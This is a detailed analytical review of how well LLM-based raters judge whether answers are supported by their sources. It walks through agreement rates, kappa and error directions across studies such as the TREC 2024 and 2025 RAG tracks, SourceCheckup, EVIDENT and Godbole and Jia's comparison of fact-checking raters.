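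The ten examples also leave the rater's true negative rate (TNR) too uncertain to tell whether the rater is excellent or mediocre. If the source supports 90% of those 95 answers, and both sides are right wherever they agree, the rater wrongly accepts about 10 answers and correctly rejects 80, for a TNR of 0.89. At the lower end of the confidence interval, where the source supports only 60%, it wrongly accepts 38 and its TNR falls to 0.68. At the upper end, its TNR is 0.98.

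Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote the answers it rated, from the same text. If it misread a passage while answering, it might well misread it again while rating. GPT-4 Turbo's answers are only a weak control for this. Bohnet and colleagues describe the full-context rater as more optimistic about Gemini's answers, which could mean it was lenient towards its own output. But faulty references would also lower Gemini's reference-based scores in particular. A model working from memory might answer that the Caller shoots a toy robot, as in the released film, and so match the reference, while a model that reads the script would not. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to rate answers from a different model that had also read the full text, which few models could do in 2024 but many can now.

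Using language models as ground-truth raters seems to matter less. In all ten examples, the rejected answer differed from the references, so the raters were following instructions. Rater errors could still account for a fair number of disagreements, since misapplying the reference 5% of the time would produce about 25 errors in 500 answers.

A stronger test would sample disagreements in both directions, plus some answers the raters agree on, and give them to readers who don't know how each rater voted. The readers of these ten examples knew the votes because of how the sample was chosen.

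### When the rater's evidence doesn't support its verdict

Bohnet and colleagues also had Gemini compare pairs of answers about *Les Misérables*, with the entire novel in its input. One question was how the relationship between the "fallen woman" (Fantine) and the "man of God" (Bishop Myriel) shapes the life of the "redeemed soul" (Jean Valjean). GPT-4 Turbo answered without the novel in its input and correctly wrote that Fantine and the bishop never meet. Gemini marked this as incorrect and wrote that the two meet when Valjean, living as Monsieur Madeleine, rescues Fantine from arrest.

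GPT-4 Turbo was right. The bishop is not in that scene, since he dies in 1821 and Javert arrests Fantine in January 1823. The rater quoted two passages as evidence, one about Madeleine's habit of staying out of the women's workroom and the other about Valjean leaving town alone. Fantine and the bishop do not appear together in either passage.

The mistake probably affected the result, because the prompt makes accuracy the main criterion and the rater chose Gemini's answer. It seems to have started with the question, which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote and which assumes a relationship between two people who never meet. Gemini's answer accepted that assumption, and GPT-4 Turbo lost a point of accuracy for correcting it. When one model writes the questions, answers them and rates the answers, a misunderstanding can go unnoticed through all three steps.

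The rater was also inconsistent. In three comparisons for a question about *The Wild Huntress*, a little-known adventure novel by Mayne Reid, it assessed the same Gemini answer, which describes how a character called Marian becomes a skilled huntress after a betrayal. The rater called the answer accurate twice, but the third time it rejected the answer as unsupported, on the grounds that the book doesn't link her hunting skills to the betrayal and suggests she had learned to hunt earlier. The third verdict seems to be the careful one. When Gemini repeated a set of comparisons with the whole of *Les Misérables* in its input, its judgments matched 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60.

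These comparisons of two answers don't give an error rate for the NarrativeQA test, which uses yes-or-no verdicts. They do show that a rater can miss the relevant passage even with the whole book in its input, and that a genuine quotation may be irrelevant to the claim. Anyone checking a verdict therefore has to decide whether the quotation supports the answer.

### Two novels without reference answers

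The NarrativeQA test was meant to justify using the rater where no reference answers exist. Bohnet and colleagues had Gemini write 1,117 questions about *Les Misérables* and 1,000 about *The Wild Huntress*, and used the full-context rater to score several systems' answers. Some systems answered from memory, some from retrieved passages of up to 4,000 tokens in total, and one from the whole book. The table gives the percentage of answers the rater accepted, with 95% confidence intervals.

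| System | Text available to it | *Les Misérables* | *The Wild Huntress* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | 87.7 ± 1.8 | 27.3 ± 2.8 |
| Claude 3 | Retrieved passages | 85.6 ± 2.1 | 72.2 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Retrieved passages | 84.6 ± 2.1 | 72.1 ± 2.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole book | 92.2 ± 1.6 | 90.0 ± 1.9 |

The models evidently knew *Les Misérables* from training, since Gemini scored 87.7% without being given the text. On the obscure novel, its score without the text fell to 27.3%.

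That low figure is some of the best evidence that the rater can reject bad answers. Even if all of those answers were unsupported, the rater wrongly accepted only 27.3% of them, a TNR of 0.727. If some were supported, and the rater accepts more than 27.3% of supported answers, its TNR was higher. So 0.727 is a lower bound for this set, subject to sampling error.

The bound applies only to answers written without the book, which can be easy to reject. For example, Claude 3, answering from memory, identified the huntress as the narrator's long-lost sister, when she is the sister of the woman he is pursuing. A model that has the book in context is more likely to make subtle mistakes, such as giving the wrong reason for Marian learning to hunt. The rater's TNR may be considerably lower on those mistakes. The 90.0% for full-context Gemini is therefore less certain than its narrow interval suggests,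 because the interval accounts only for the choice of questions and not for the rater's errors.

### Do the two kinds of rater rank systems alike?

The researchers also used NarrativeQA to compare rankings. There were seven systems: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each answering both from memory and from retrieved passages, and Gemini with the full text. A rater saw two systems' answers to the same question and chose the better one. A Bradley-Terry model, a method also used to rate chess players, then turned these choices into a strength γ for each system, such that

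probability that system i beats system j = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

In the same researchers' ranking for *Les Misérables*, Gemini has a strength of 3.47 with full context and 0.82 with retrieved passages, so the rater would be expected to prefer the full-context answer 81% of the time.

On NarrativeQA, the ground-truth rater and the full-context rater ranked the systems in broadly the same order. Systems answering from memory were near the bottom, those with retrieved passages were in the middle, and full-context Gemini was clearly first. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the three groups had very different amounts of information. Of the 21 possible pairs of the seven systems, 15 contain systems from different groups. A rater that ordered the groups correctly but guessed within them would still have an expected Kendall's tau of 15/21, or 0.71.

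The main exception was within a group, where the full-context rater gave Claude 3 Opus with retrieved passages an unusually high rating. Bohnet and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency to add detail. For example, the reference answer to how a character called Gus dies is that someone stabs him with an ice pick. All three systems with retrieved passages mentioned the ice pick and the neck, but only Claude added that it happened in an elevator.

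The prompt for these comparisons tells the rater to judge accuracy and to return "Equal" if both answers are correct, so the rater seems to have rewarded detail against its instructions. A ground-truth rater is less likely to do this because it can't confirm the extra details from a short reference. Developers who want to rank systems only by support should probably rate each answer separately, or check how often the rater returns "Equal" for pairs that people consider equally correct.

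The full-context rater can also overlook missing information. One question asks what happens when a character called Spinner is mistaken for someone else. In the reference answers, he is murdered. The three systems with retrieved passages answered that thugs attack him or drag him into a garage, and none mentioned a murder. The researchers present this as a case where all three answers are correct and Claude's is merely more detailed. The script may well support all three, but they leave out what the question was probably about.

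### Later comparisons

The closest later study is *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025), which cleaned up the book questions in NarrativeQA's test set. Eight of the 177 books had a summary that didn't match the text, which affected 320 questions, about 6% of the book questions. Some individual reference answers were also plainly wrong. For example, one reference answer to the question of how the heroine of *Zuleika Dobson* chooses to leave Oxford was "All of the undergraduate students." After unsuitable books were removed, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed 38% of the remaining questions or answers, although many of the changes only reworded them.

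This clean-up would miss some of the problems in the ten examples because Claude compared the questions and answers with the summary, not the book, so it could not detect when a summary and its text disagreed about a detail. However, Bonomo and colleagues removed all the film scripts, which had the three clearest reference errors.

They then tested whether a rater does better when it sees more than the reference answers. Seven systems answered 500 questions from each version of the dataset, and two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5. Three models also scored them, either with the references alone or with the plot summary as well. The table gives Kendall's tau between each model's ranking of the systems and the human ranking.

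| Rater | Original, references only | Original, with summary | Cleaned, references only | Cleaned, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Adding the summary raised tau in all six comparisons. Bonomo and colleagues explain that the summary lets the rater accept a valid answer that differs from the references. For the two larger models, adding the summary made more difference than cleaning the references, which slightly lowered tau for GPT-4.1. This fits the view that many NarrativeQA references are incomplete rather than wrong. But with only seven systems, the uncertainty is large. GPT-4.1's interval on the cleaned questions is −0.14 to 0.71 without the summary and 0.20 to 0.90 with it. A rater that reads the summary will also repeat any mistakes in the summary,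 which a rater with the whole book can avoid.

*HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (2026) comes closer to the original design, using questions about French parliamentary debates from 1870 to 1940. People checked answers against the source documents, and a language model judged them against either a reference answer or the documents used to write the question. When given the documents, the model accepted all 20 answers that people had marked correct. That suggests a high true positive rate, with an interval from about 84% to 100%, but a rater that accepts every answer would get the same result on those 20.

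Giving a rater a reference as well as the source can make it flag more correct sentences as errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this on summaries of news articles, where the rater had to find sentences containing errors. The rater wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article and 70% when it also had a human-written reference summary, which was much closer to its behaviour with only the reference. It apparently treated differences from the reference as errors, even though two good summaries of an article can select different facts. The paper's exploratory run on questions with a single correct answer indicates that the effect depends on the task. Bonomo and colleagues' raters did better with both inputs, but their instructions allowed them to disregard the references when the summary supported an answer.

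## How often do LLM raters agree with human raters?

In studies from 2024 to 2026, LLM raters and people gave the same verdict on between 56% and 91% of items. Much of that range comes from differences in study design, such as how many labels the rater could choose from and whether researchers compared it with one person or a panel. The 56% figure comes from the largest study, at TREC in 2024, but evidence from that study suggests that two people would agree on at most about 70% of the same items.

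### AutoAIS in 2022

Bohnet and colleagues (2022) compared their AutoAIS classifier for attributed question answering with the majority vote of human raters on 1,000 questions. Across systems, the human and AutoAIS scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. Within a single system, the correlation across individual questions was much lower and varied between systems. They therefore recommend using AutoAIS to compare systems during development and warn against giving much weight to its individual verdicts.

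Even the system scores contain uneven errors. Six of the systems found passages with a neural search model before answering, and AutoAIS scored all six within one point of the human figures. It scored six others, which used keyword search, 2 to 7 points below the human figures. For example, people scored one neural-search system 51.0% and one keyword-search system 48.5%, while AutoAIS scored them 50.1% and 42.9%, nearly tripling the gap. A rater with the same error rates on both systems would have shrunk the gap. The correlation is still high, partly because the human scores range widely, from 26% to 66%.

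### The TREC 2024 support study

The largest comparison of a general-purpose language model with people comes from the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track at TREC. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with assessors whom NIST had trained for the task, using answers from 45 submitted systems on 36 topics. The topics came from Bing search logs and call for long answers, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships".

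Each system split its answer into sentences and cited passages for them. Passages were typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, and a sentence could cite up to 20. GPT-4o and the assessors judged only the first passage cited for each sentence, because the researchers could not afford to have people read every citation and preferred to cover more topics. This rule was the same for GPT-4o and the assessors, so it doesn't explain why they disagreed.

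GPT-4o and the assessors used TREC's three grades of support. According to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, the longer version of the study, GPT-4o's prompt suggested the AIS test of asking whether one could accurately say "according to the citation" followed by the sentence. GPT-4o returned a label without an explanation.

The assessors labelled 6,742 items from scratch on 22 topics. The table compares their labels with GPT-4o's, as shares of all items.

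| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
| Partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| Total | 18.0% | 35.9% | 46.1% | 100% |

The labels match on 13.7 + 11.9 + 30.4 = 56% of items. Based on the totals, the agreement expected by chance is 0.347 × 0.180 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.408 × 0.461, or about 34%. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33.

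Most disagreements are by one grade. GPT-4o and the assessor chose opposite ends of the scale on only 7.4% of items. Weighted kappa, with half credit for neighbouring grades, is 0.43.

GPT-4o gave the higher label on 31% of items, and the assessor did on 13%. With TREC's weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average support is 0.64 by GPT-4o's labels and 0.53 by the assessors', so using GPT-4o alone would raise the systems' average score by 0.11.

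### When assessors saw GPT-4o's label

On the other 14 topics, with 4,165 items, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own.

| | Assessors worked from scratch | Assessors saw GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| One grade apart | 37% | 20% |
| Opposite ends of the scale | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Average support, GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.65 |
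| Average support, assessors | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The assessors saw GPT-4o's labels when choosing their own, so the 72% does not measure how well GPT-4o matches independent human judgement. People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. An assessor who is torn between "partial" and "no support" can simply accept GPT-4o's label, and this counts as agreement. If the assessors had accepted every label without reading the passage, agreement would have been 100%, however bad the labels were.

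The pattern of disagreements fits this explanation. One-grade disagreements, which are mostly close calls, fell by almost half, while disagreements between full and no support were as common as before. The assessors apparently deferred to GPT-4o on borderline items and overruled it when they thought it was plainly wrong.

If the two sets of topics were equally hard, seeing the label turned about 37% of would-be disagreements into agreements (16 points out of 44). Some of these changes were probably improvements, because a label of "full support" can prompt an assessor to look again for a line they had missed. But to tell improvements from deference, the researchers would need different assessors to label the same items with and without the suggestion. The 56% is therefore the better estimate of GPT-4o's agreement with people.

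### Ranking the 45 systems

The two sets of labels ranked the systems similarly. On the from-scratch topics, Kendall's tau was 0.88 for weighted precision and 0.89 for weighted recall. On the topics where assessors saw the label, it was 0.79 for weighted precision and 0.82 for weighted recall. A tau of 0.88 means that the two rankings order about 6% of system pairs differently, and a tau of 0.79 means about 10%.

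The rankings agreed less well on the topics where the labels agreed better, probably because each system's score there averages over 14 topics instead of 22 and is therefore noisier. When Thakur and colleagues ranked the systems on one topic at a time, tau averaged only 0.60 for precision and 0.64 for recall on the from-scratch topics.

Agreement on recall is slightly inflated because a sentence without a citation automatically counts as unsupported in both sets of scores. A system that leaves many sentences uncited therefore gets low recall from both GPT-4o and the human assessors, without either judging those sentences. One system that used GPT-4o had a human-rated precision of 0.70 but a recall of only 0.45 for this reason. Precision is the fairer test of the rater because it ignores uncited sentences.

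### Re-judging the disagreements

To check whether GPT-4o or the assessor was right when they disagreed, Thakur and colleagues drew 15 disagreements from almost every topic, 537 in total. A person independent of the NIST assessors then labelled them from scratch.

| The independent person's label | Assessors had worked from scratch | Assessors had seen GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Matches GPT-4o | 51% (kappa 0.29) | 52% (kappa 0.27) |
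| Matches the assessor | 31% (kappa −0.03) | 37% (kappa 0.07) |
| Matches neither | 18% | 11% |

The researchers take this as a sign that LLM raters can be a reliable alternative to people. The kappas are easy to overinterpret, though, because the sample contains only items on which GPT-4o and the assessor had already disagreed. The kappa of −0.03 between two people therefore doesn't show that human judgement of support is worthless. The sample leaves out all the easy items, and on each remaining item the independent person can match GPT-4o or the assessor, but not both. Someone choosing among the three labels at random would match each of them about a third of the time.

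To estimate agreement on all the from-scratch items, one also needs to know how the independent person would label the 56% on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed. Call the share of those items on which this person would give the same label q. Then, approximately,

agreement with GPT-4o = 0.56q + 0.44 × 0.51 = 0.56q + 0.22

agreement with the assessor = 0.56q + 0.44 × 0.31 = 0.56q + 0.14.

If q is 0.9, the independent person agrees with GPT-4o on 73% of all items and with the assessor on 64%. The gap is about 9 points whatever q is, which is a much smaller advantage than the kappas suggest. (The estimate is rough because the researchers sampled the same number of disagreements from each topic, regardless of how many it had.)

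The same formula implies that the independent person and the assessor would give the same label on only about 70% of items, even if q were 1. GPT-4o's 56% is still lower than one would hope, but it should be compared with a human rate somewhere under 70% rather than with perfect agreement.

The independent person may also have sided with GPT-4o because both were lenient. On the from-scratch topics, GPT-4o gave the higher label in 70% of the disagreements. The independent person chose "full support" for 50% of the sample, while the assessors chose "no support" for 47% of it and GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half. A lenient judge would often side with whoever gave the higher label, even if GPT-4o had read the passages no more carefully than the assessors. With only one re-judge, it is hard to tell a more accurate reading from a more lenient one.

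Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, labelled the same sample using GPT-4o's prompt. On the from-scratch items, it had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Its agreement with GPT-4o is only weak evidence that GPT-4o's labels are correct, since language models may well misread a passage in the same way.

### Mistakes on both sides

Thakur and colleagues also read through disagreements to see what went wrong. GPT-4o sometimes treated related terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as equivalent. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and rated the whole sentence as fully supported when the passage supported only the beginning. It also rated sentences as partially supported when they shared a theme with the passage but had no support in it.

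The assessors' mistakes came mostly from careless reading. They missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage and marked the sentence as unsupported. Occasionally they marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage contained nothing relevant, and the researchers suspect they did so because they already knew the fact.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* prints examples from the Taylor Swift topic:

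- One sentence says that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gives both ages, but the assessor chose "no support". GPT-4o correctly chose "full support".
- Another says that Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup with Conor Kennedy. The printed passage is an introduction that never mentions Styles. The assessor chose "full support", and GPT-4o correctly chose "no support".
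- A third says that Swift dated 17-year-old Taylor Lautner when she was 20, and that this was controversial. The passage gives the ages and calls the relationship possibly illegal in many states. The assessor chose "full support". GPT-4o chose "partial support", which the researchers count as an error.

Another of GPT-4o's supposed errors is debatable. The sentence says that "some partners" reportedly took advantage of Swift's naivety, while the printed passage names only one, John Mayer. The researchers consider the sentence fully supported and mark GPT-4o's "partial support" as wrong. A strict reader applying the AIS rule could also choose "partial support". Cases like this have no clear right answer, so they limit agreement between any two raters, human or LLM.

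### TREC 2025 and Auto-Judge

TREC repeated the comparison in 2025 with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and longer queries of several sentences. The comparison covers 17 of these queries. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the systems ranked similarly whether the model or the assessors scored them, and they call the model a reliable surrogate for ranking systems. The scores they publish for 55 systems give a Kendall's tau of about 0.84 for weighted recall, close to the 2024 results.

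The model's recall scores were again higher than the assessors', by about 13 points on average, compared with an 11-point gap in average support in 2024. The difference varied widely between systems. One system scored 0.35 with the model and 0.31 with the assessors, while another scored 0.79 with the model and 0.48 with the assessors, which moved it from 17th place in the assessors' ranking to 6th in the model's. A developer who relied on the model's ranking would have badly misjudged that system, even though the overall correlation was high.

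A newer TREC project tests the raters themselves. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of answers from three TREC 2025 tracks on which researchers can run their own raters. The organisers withhold the official scores until the end of each evaluation cycle to keep models from learning them in training.

In the pilot's one test of citation support, Llama 3.1 70B read each sentence and its cited document and answered "yes" or "no". The resulting ranking of systems had a tau of 0.47 with the official ranking, which was based on the share of supported sentences. The official scores for that track came from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the tau doesn't measure agreement with people. Even though the two models are closely related, they put roughly a quarter of the pairs of systems in opposite orders. Farzi and colleagues attribute this to the different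 model versions and to a different way of averaging the verdicts.

### Checks by experts

Human validation is hard in medicine because the raters need to be doctors. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a system that poses medical questions to language models, splits their answers into statements and checks whether the cited sources support them. The preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports 88% agreement between SourceCheckup and the consensus of three US-licensed physicians. According to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, the rater was GPT-4, and it agreed with the consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

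That comparison is less favourable to GPT-4 than it sounds, because a consensus of three doctors is more accurate than any one of them. Suppose each doctor gives the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two doctors then agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The majority of three is right 97% of the time, so a fourth doctor of the same ability would agree with it on 88% of items. In this example, a model with 88% agreement is only as good as one doctor. To show that a model does better than a doctor, researchers should compare the model's rate of agreement with the consensus to the rate at which each doctor agrees with the consensus of the others.

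Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, tested a GPT-4 rater on technical support conversations at Dell. Two experts gave yes-or-no verdicts on 60 replies, using the same case details and retrieved passages as the rater. The rater agreed with the experts' majority vote on 88% of replies when judging hallucination, meaning claims that the retrieved passages don't support. It agreed on 91% when judging whether the reply kept identifiers such as error codes intact, and on 84% when judging whether the suggested steps fitted the case.

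With 60 replies, the 95% confidence interval for the hallucination figure is about 78% to 94%. When two experts disagree, neither label has a majority, so those replies need a tie-break. If the researchers dropped them instead, the hardest cases would be missing and agreement would look higher than it is.

The 91% agreement on identifiers may be no better than a rater would get by always answering "intact". In the main experiment, the rater's average score for identifiers was between 0.93 and 0.96 out of 1, which suggests that few replies corrupted any. Chhabra and colleagues note that most disagreements were over borderline cases, such as replies that referred to an identifier only implicitly.

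### Agents that browse the web

The highest agreement comes from *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which studied a more complicated task. Agents operate a web browser and then answer a request, such as finding compact furniture for occasional guests. The rater, Qwen3-VL-235B, decides whether the answer completes the task, whether the agent saw the necessary evidence and whether that evidence supports the answer's main claims. It works from screenshots that the agent recorded, so later changes to the website don't affect its ratings.

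The rater agreed with human labels on 91% of 126 browsing sessions (95% confidence interval about 85% to 95%), with a kappa of 0.86. The average over three raters was 90%, with a kappa of 0.85. These figures imply chance agreement of about 36%, which is too low for a yes-or-no label if the humans and the rater assigned "yes" at similar rates. The comparison therefore probably covers the paper's four outcomes: a failed task, a success without the necessary evidence, a success with unsupported claims, and a fully supported success.

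Not all of that agreement concerns support. The rater and the human labels nearly always matched on whether the task was complete, and most disagreements were about evidence, particularly in tasks that depended on images or page layout. In one case, the rater missed supporting details in a product photo and left them out of its notes. In another, the rater applied a stricter standard than the person did. The person accepted evidence from a page of search results, while Qwen and one other model required the agent to open the city's own alerts page.

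The form of the input made a large difference. In the main method, the rater first writes down the text and visual details in the screenshots and then judges the answer from those notes. Nam and colleagues compared this with giving the same model the screenshots directly:

| What the rater judged from | Sessions of 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its notes on the screenshots | 89% | 97% | 89% |
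| All screenshots, at lower resolution | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Groups of eight screenshots | 63% | 58% | 58% |

An agreement rate thus applies to the whole rating procedure, including the prompt and how the model receives the source. A developer who uses Qwen3-VL-235B with raw screenshots should not expect 91% agreement.

The study also reports that people agreed with each other about which evidence a task requires on 48 of 50 tasks. This agreement doesn't cover whether an agent's answer met the requirement, so it isn't a human benchmark for the rater's 91%. In a separate check, three people reviewed 27 sessions that looked successful but in which the rater had found evidence missing, and all three agreed with the rater on 25. This is good evidence that these negative verdicts are usually right, but it doesn't show how often the rater wrongly passed a session.

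### Why the figures differ

| Study | Rater | Items | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2024, from scratch | GPT-4o | 6,742 | 56% | At most about 70% |
| TREC 2024, label shown | GPT-4o | 4,165 | 72% | — |
| SourceCheckup | GPT-4 | Hundreds | 88% | Lower than the rater's |
| Dell, hallucination | GPT-4 | 60 | 88% | — |
| EVIDENT | Qwen3-VL-235B | 126 | 91% | — |

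The number of labels explains a good deal of the gap between TREC and the two expert checks. A rater has more ways to disagree on a three-grade scale than on a yes-or-no question. The from-scratch TREC labels can be reduced to two in either of two ways, with the assessors' labels as the ground truth:

| "Partial support" counts as | Agreement | Kappa | TPR | TNR | Supported, by assessors | Supported, by GPT-4o |
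|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported (the AIS rule) | 74% | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 41% | 46% |
| Supported | 75% | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 65% | 82% |

Either way, agreement rises from 56% to about 75%, closing more than half of the gap to 88%. The two versions have almost the same agreement rate, but GPT-4o's errors differ greatly between them. Under the AIS rule, it makes both kinds of error at similar rates. If partial support counts as support, it accepts nearly everything the assessors accept, but also 60% of what they reject. An agreement rate from a yes-or-no study is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the raters classified partly supported claims.

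Finer scales lower agreement further. In another part of TREC 2025, assessors graded the relevance of passages on a five-point scale. GPT-OSS 120B, which ranked systems well on support, matched the assessors' grade on only 34% of items, with a kappa of 0.21, and no other submission did better. Only part of that drop is due to the scale, because relevance is a different question from support.

Agreement also depends on whether the rater is compared with one person or a group. At TREC, GPT-4o was compared with a single assessor, whose mistakes could lower agreement. SourceCheckup used a consensus, which removes many individual mistakes. In the example with the doctors, replacing one doctor with a panel of three raises the same rater's agreement from 82% to 88%.

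The raters also judge different units. SourceCheckup splits an answer into statements, while a TREC sentence may combine several claims, only some of which the passage supports. The assessors rated a quarter of the sentences as partially supported, and GPT-4o rated more than a third that way. Reasonable people are most likely to disagree about these sentences.

It's harder to say how much the choice of model contributes, because no two of these studies tested different models on the same items and human labels. Newer models generally understand text better, which may partly explain EVIDENT's high agreement. But GPT-OSS 120B was about as generous relative to NIST's assessors in 2025 as GPT-4o was in 2024. If much of the difference between models and assessors comes from where each draws the line between partial and no support, a more capable model won't remove it unless it is instructed to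 draw the line where the assessors do.

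## Do raters accept too much or reject too much?

Raters make both mistakes, and the same rater can be too lenient on one set of answers and too strict on another. The broadest evidence comes from Godbole and Jia, who tested five raters on claims labelled by people. On average, four of the five were more likely to accept an unsupported claim than to reject a supported one. They still often overestimated the number of unsupported claims, because most claims in most of the datasets were supported, which gave the raters many more chances to reject wrongly than to accept wrongly.

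### Five raters on the same claims

Godbole and Jia used LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people had labelled whether a document fully supports a claim. They split one of them, RAGTruth, into its four parts because the texts differ so much, which gave them 14 datasets. The claims come from news and meeting summaries, long answers to questions, chatbot replies, Wikipedia sentences and descriptions of businesses. Nearly all of them are single sentences.

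Two of the raters, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are general-purpose models from OpenAI. The other three are open models trained for this task: Bespoke-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and the much smaller MiniCheck-FT5 and MiniCheck-RoBERTa. The table gives their averages over the 14 datasets.

| Rater | Accepts this share of unsupported claims | Rejects this share of supported claims | Balanced accuracy |
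|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 34% | 12% | 77% |
| Bespoke-7B | 31% | 16% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35% | 21% | 72% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 31% | 24% | 73% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 24% | 29% | 73% |

These averages hide large differences between datasets. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 71% of the unsupported claims in one set of news summaries. In FactCheck-GPT, a set of ChatGPT's replies, it accepted only 15% of the unsupported claims but rejected 26% of the supported ones. On ExpertQA, Bespoke-7B's TPR and TNR were nearly the reverse of GPT-4 Turbo's, and both raters had a balanced accuracy of only about 60%, when guessing would give 50%.

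Raters with nearly equal balanced accuracy also flag different claims. Among all the claims that either GPT-4 Turbo or Bespoke-7B flagged as unsupported, Godbole and Jia calculated the share that both flagged. It was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. For example, if each rater flags 100 claims and they have 60 in common, the share is 60 out of 140, or 43%. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a system gets wrong would therefore see rather different problems depending on the rater.

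### The same rater can err in either direction

TofuEval, one of the sources in the collection, contains summaries of interviews and council meetings. On the interviews, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Bespoke-7B underestimated the share of unsupported claims for all six systems that wrote summaries, while the two MiniCheck raters overestimated it for all six. All five raters had balanced accuracies between 66% and 72%, so one could not tell from balanced accuracy that they would err in opposite directions. The table shows the system for which GPT-4 Turbo's estimate was furthest off.

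| Labels from | Unsupported claims | Error (points) | Summaries with an unsupported claim | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.2% | | 49.0% | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3% | −12.9 | 19.2% | −29.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.7% | −5.6 | 37.5% | −11.5 |
| Bespoke-7B | 15.7% | −3.5 | 40.4% | −8.7 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 24.8% | +5.6 | 64.4% | +15.4 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 31.4% | +12.2 | 78.8% | +29.8 |

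GPT-3.5 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 1 to 6 points on the interview half of TofuEval and overestimated it by 10 to 21 points on the council meeting half. The task and most of the systems' error rates were the same in both halves, so a developer who had checked the rater on interviews would have had little reason to expect it to overestimate on meetings.

On RAGTruth, the raters nearly always overestimated the share of unsupported claims. Five raters scored six systems on each of the dataset's four parts, and their estimates were lower than the human figure in only four of the 120 comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo's largest errors were in the question-answering part, where unsupported claims were rarest. For example, people found 3.6% of Llama 2 70B's claims there unsupported, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 21.0%. Even if GPT-4 Turbo had caught every unsupported claim, more than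 four out of five of its flags would have been false alarms.

A rater's bias depends on the true share of supported answers. In that part of RAGTruth, almost all of Llama's claims were supported, and GPT-4 Turbo rejected 17% of the supported ones, so wrong rejections were the more common error. On the TofuEval interviews, about a fifth of the claims were unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 59% of those and rejected only 4% of the supported claims, so wrong acceptances were more common.

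Such errors also affect what researchers conclude about the systems. On the interviews, researchers using GPT-4 Turbo's labels would underestimate the best system's room for improvement by 12 points, while those using MiniCheck-RoBERTa's would overestimate it by 11. Raters can also overestimate error rates more for weaker systems than for strong ones. On RAGTruth's recent news articles, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the lowest error rate among the 7-billion-parameter systems by 7.3 points, but the lowest among OpenAI's larger systems by only 0.8.

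Godbole and Jia also checked comparisons between pairs of systems on eight datasets. They counted a comparison as wrong if the rater found a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the human labels showed. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on 26% of pairs and Bespoke-7B on 20%. Raters very rarely ranked a significantly worse system as significantly better.

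### How claim errors add up over an answer

Godbole and Jia count a whole answer as supported only if all of its claims are. In the TofuEval table, this roughly doubles most of the errors, whichever direction they are in. If unsupported claims fall at random among answers with n claims each, then

share of answers with an unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ,

where u is the share of claims that are unsupported. With three claims per answer, the 19.2% from the human labels becomes 47%, and GPT-4 Turbo's 6.3% becomes 18%. A gap of 13 points between them has grown to 29. These figures are close to the actual ones in the table (49% and 19%), so summaries of about three sentences would explain most of the growth.

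Wrong rejections matter more as answers get longer. Suppose a rater accepts 95% of supported claims (a TPR of 0.95) and passes an answer only if it accepts every claim. If its errors are independent, it passes a fully supported answer with ten claims about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 20 claims, this falls to 36%, so the rater would reject most fully supported answers of that length.

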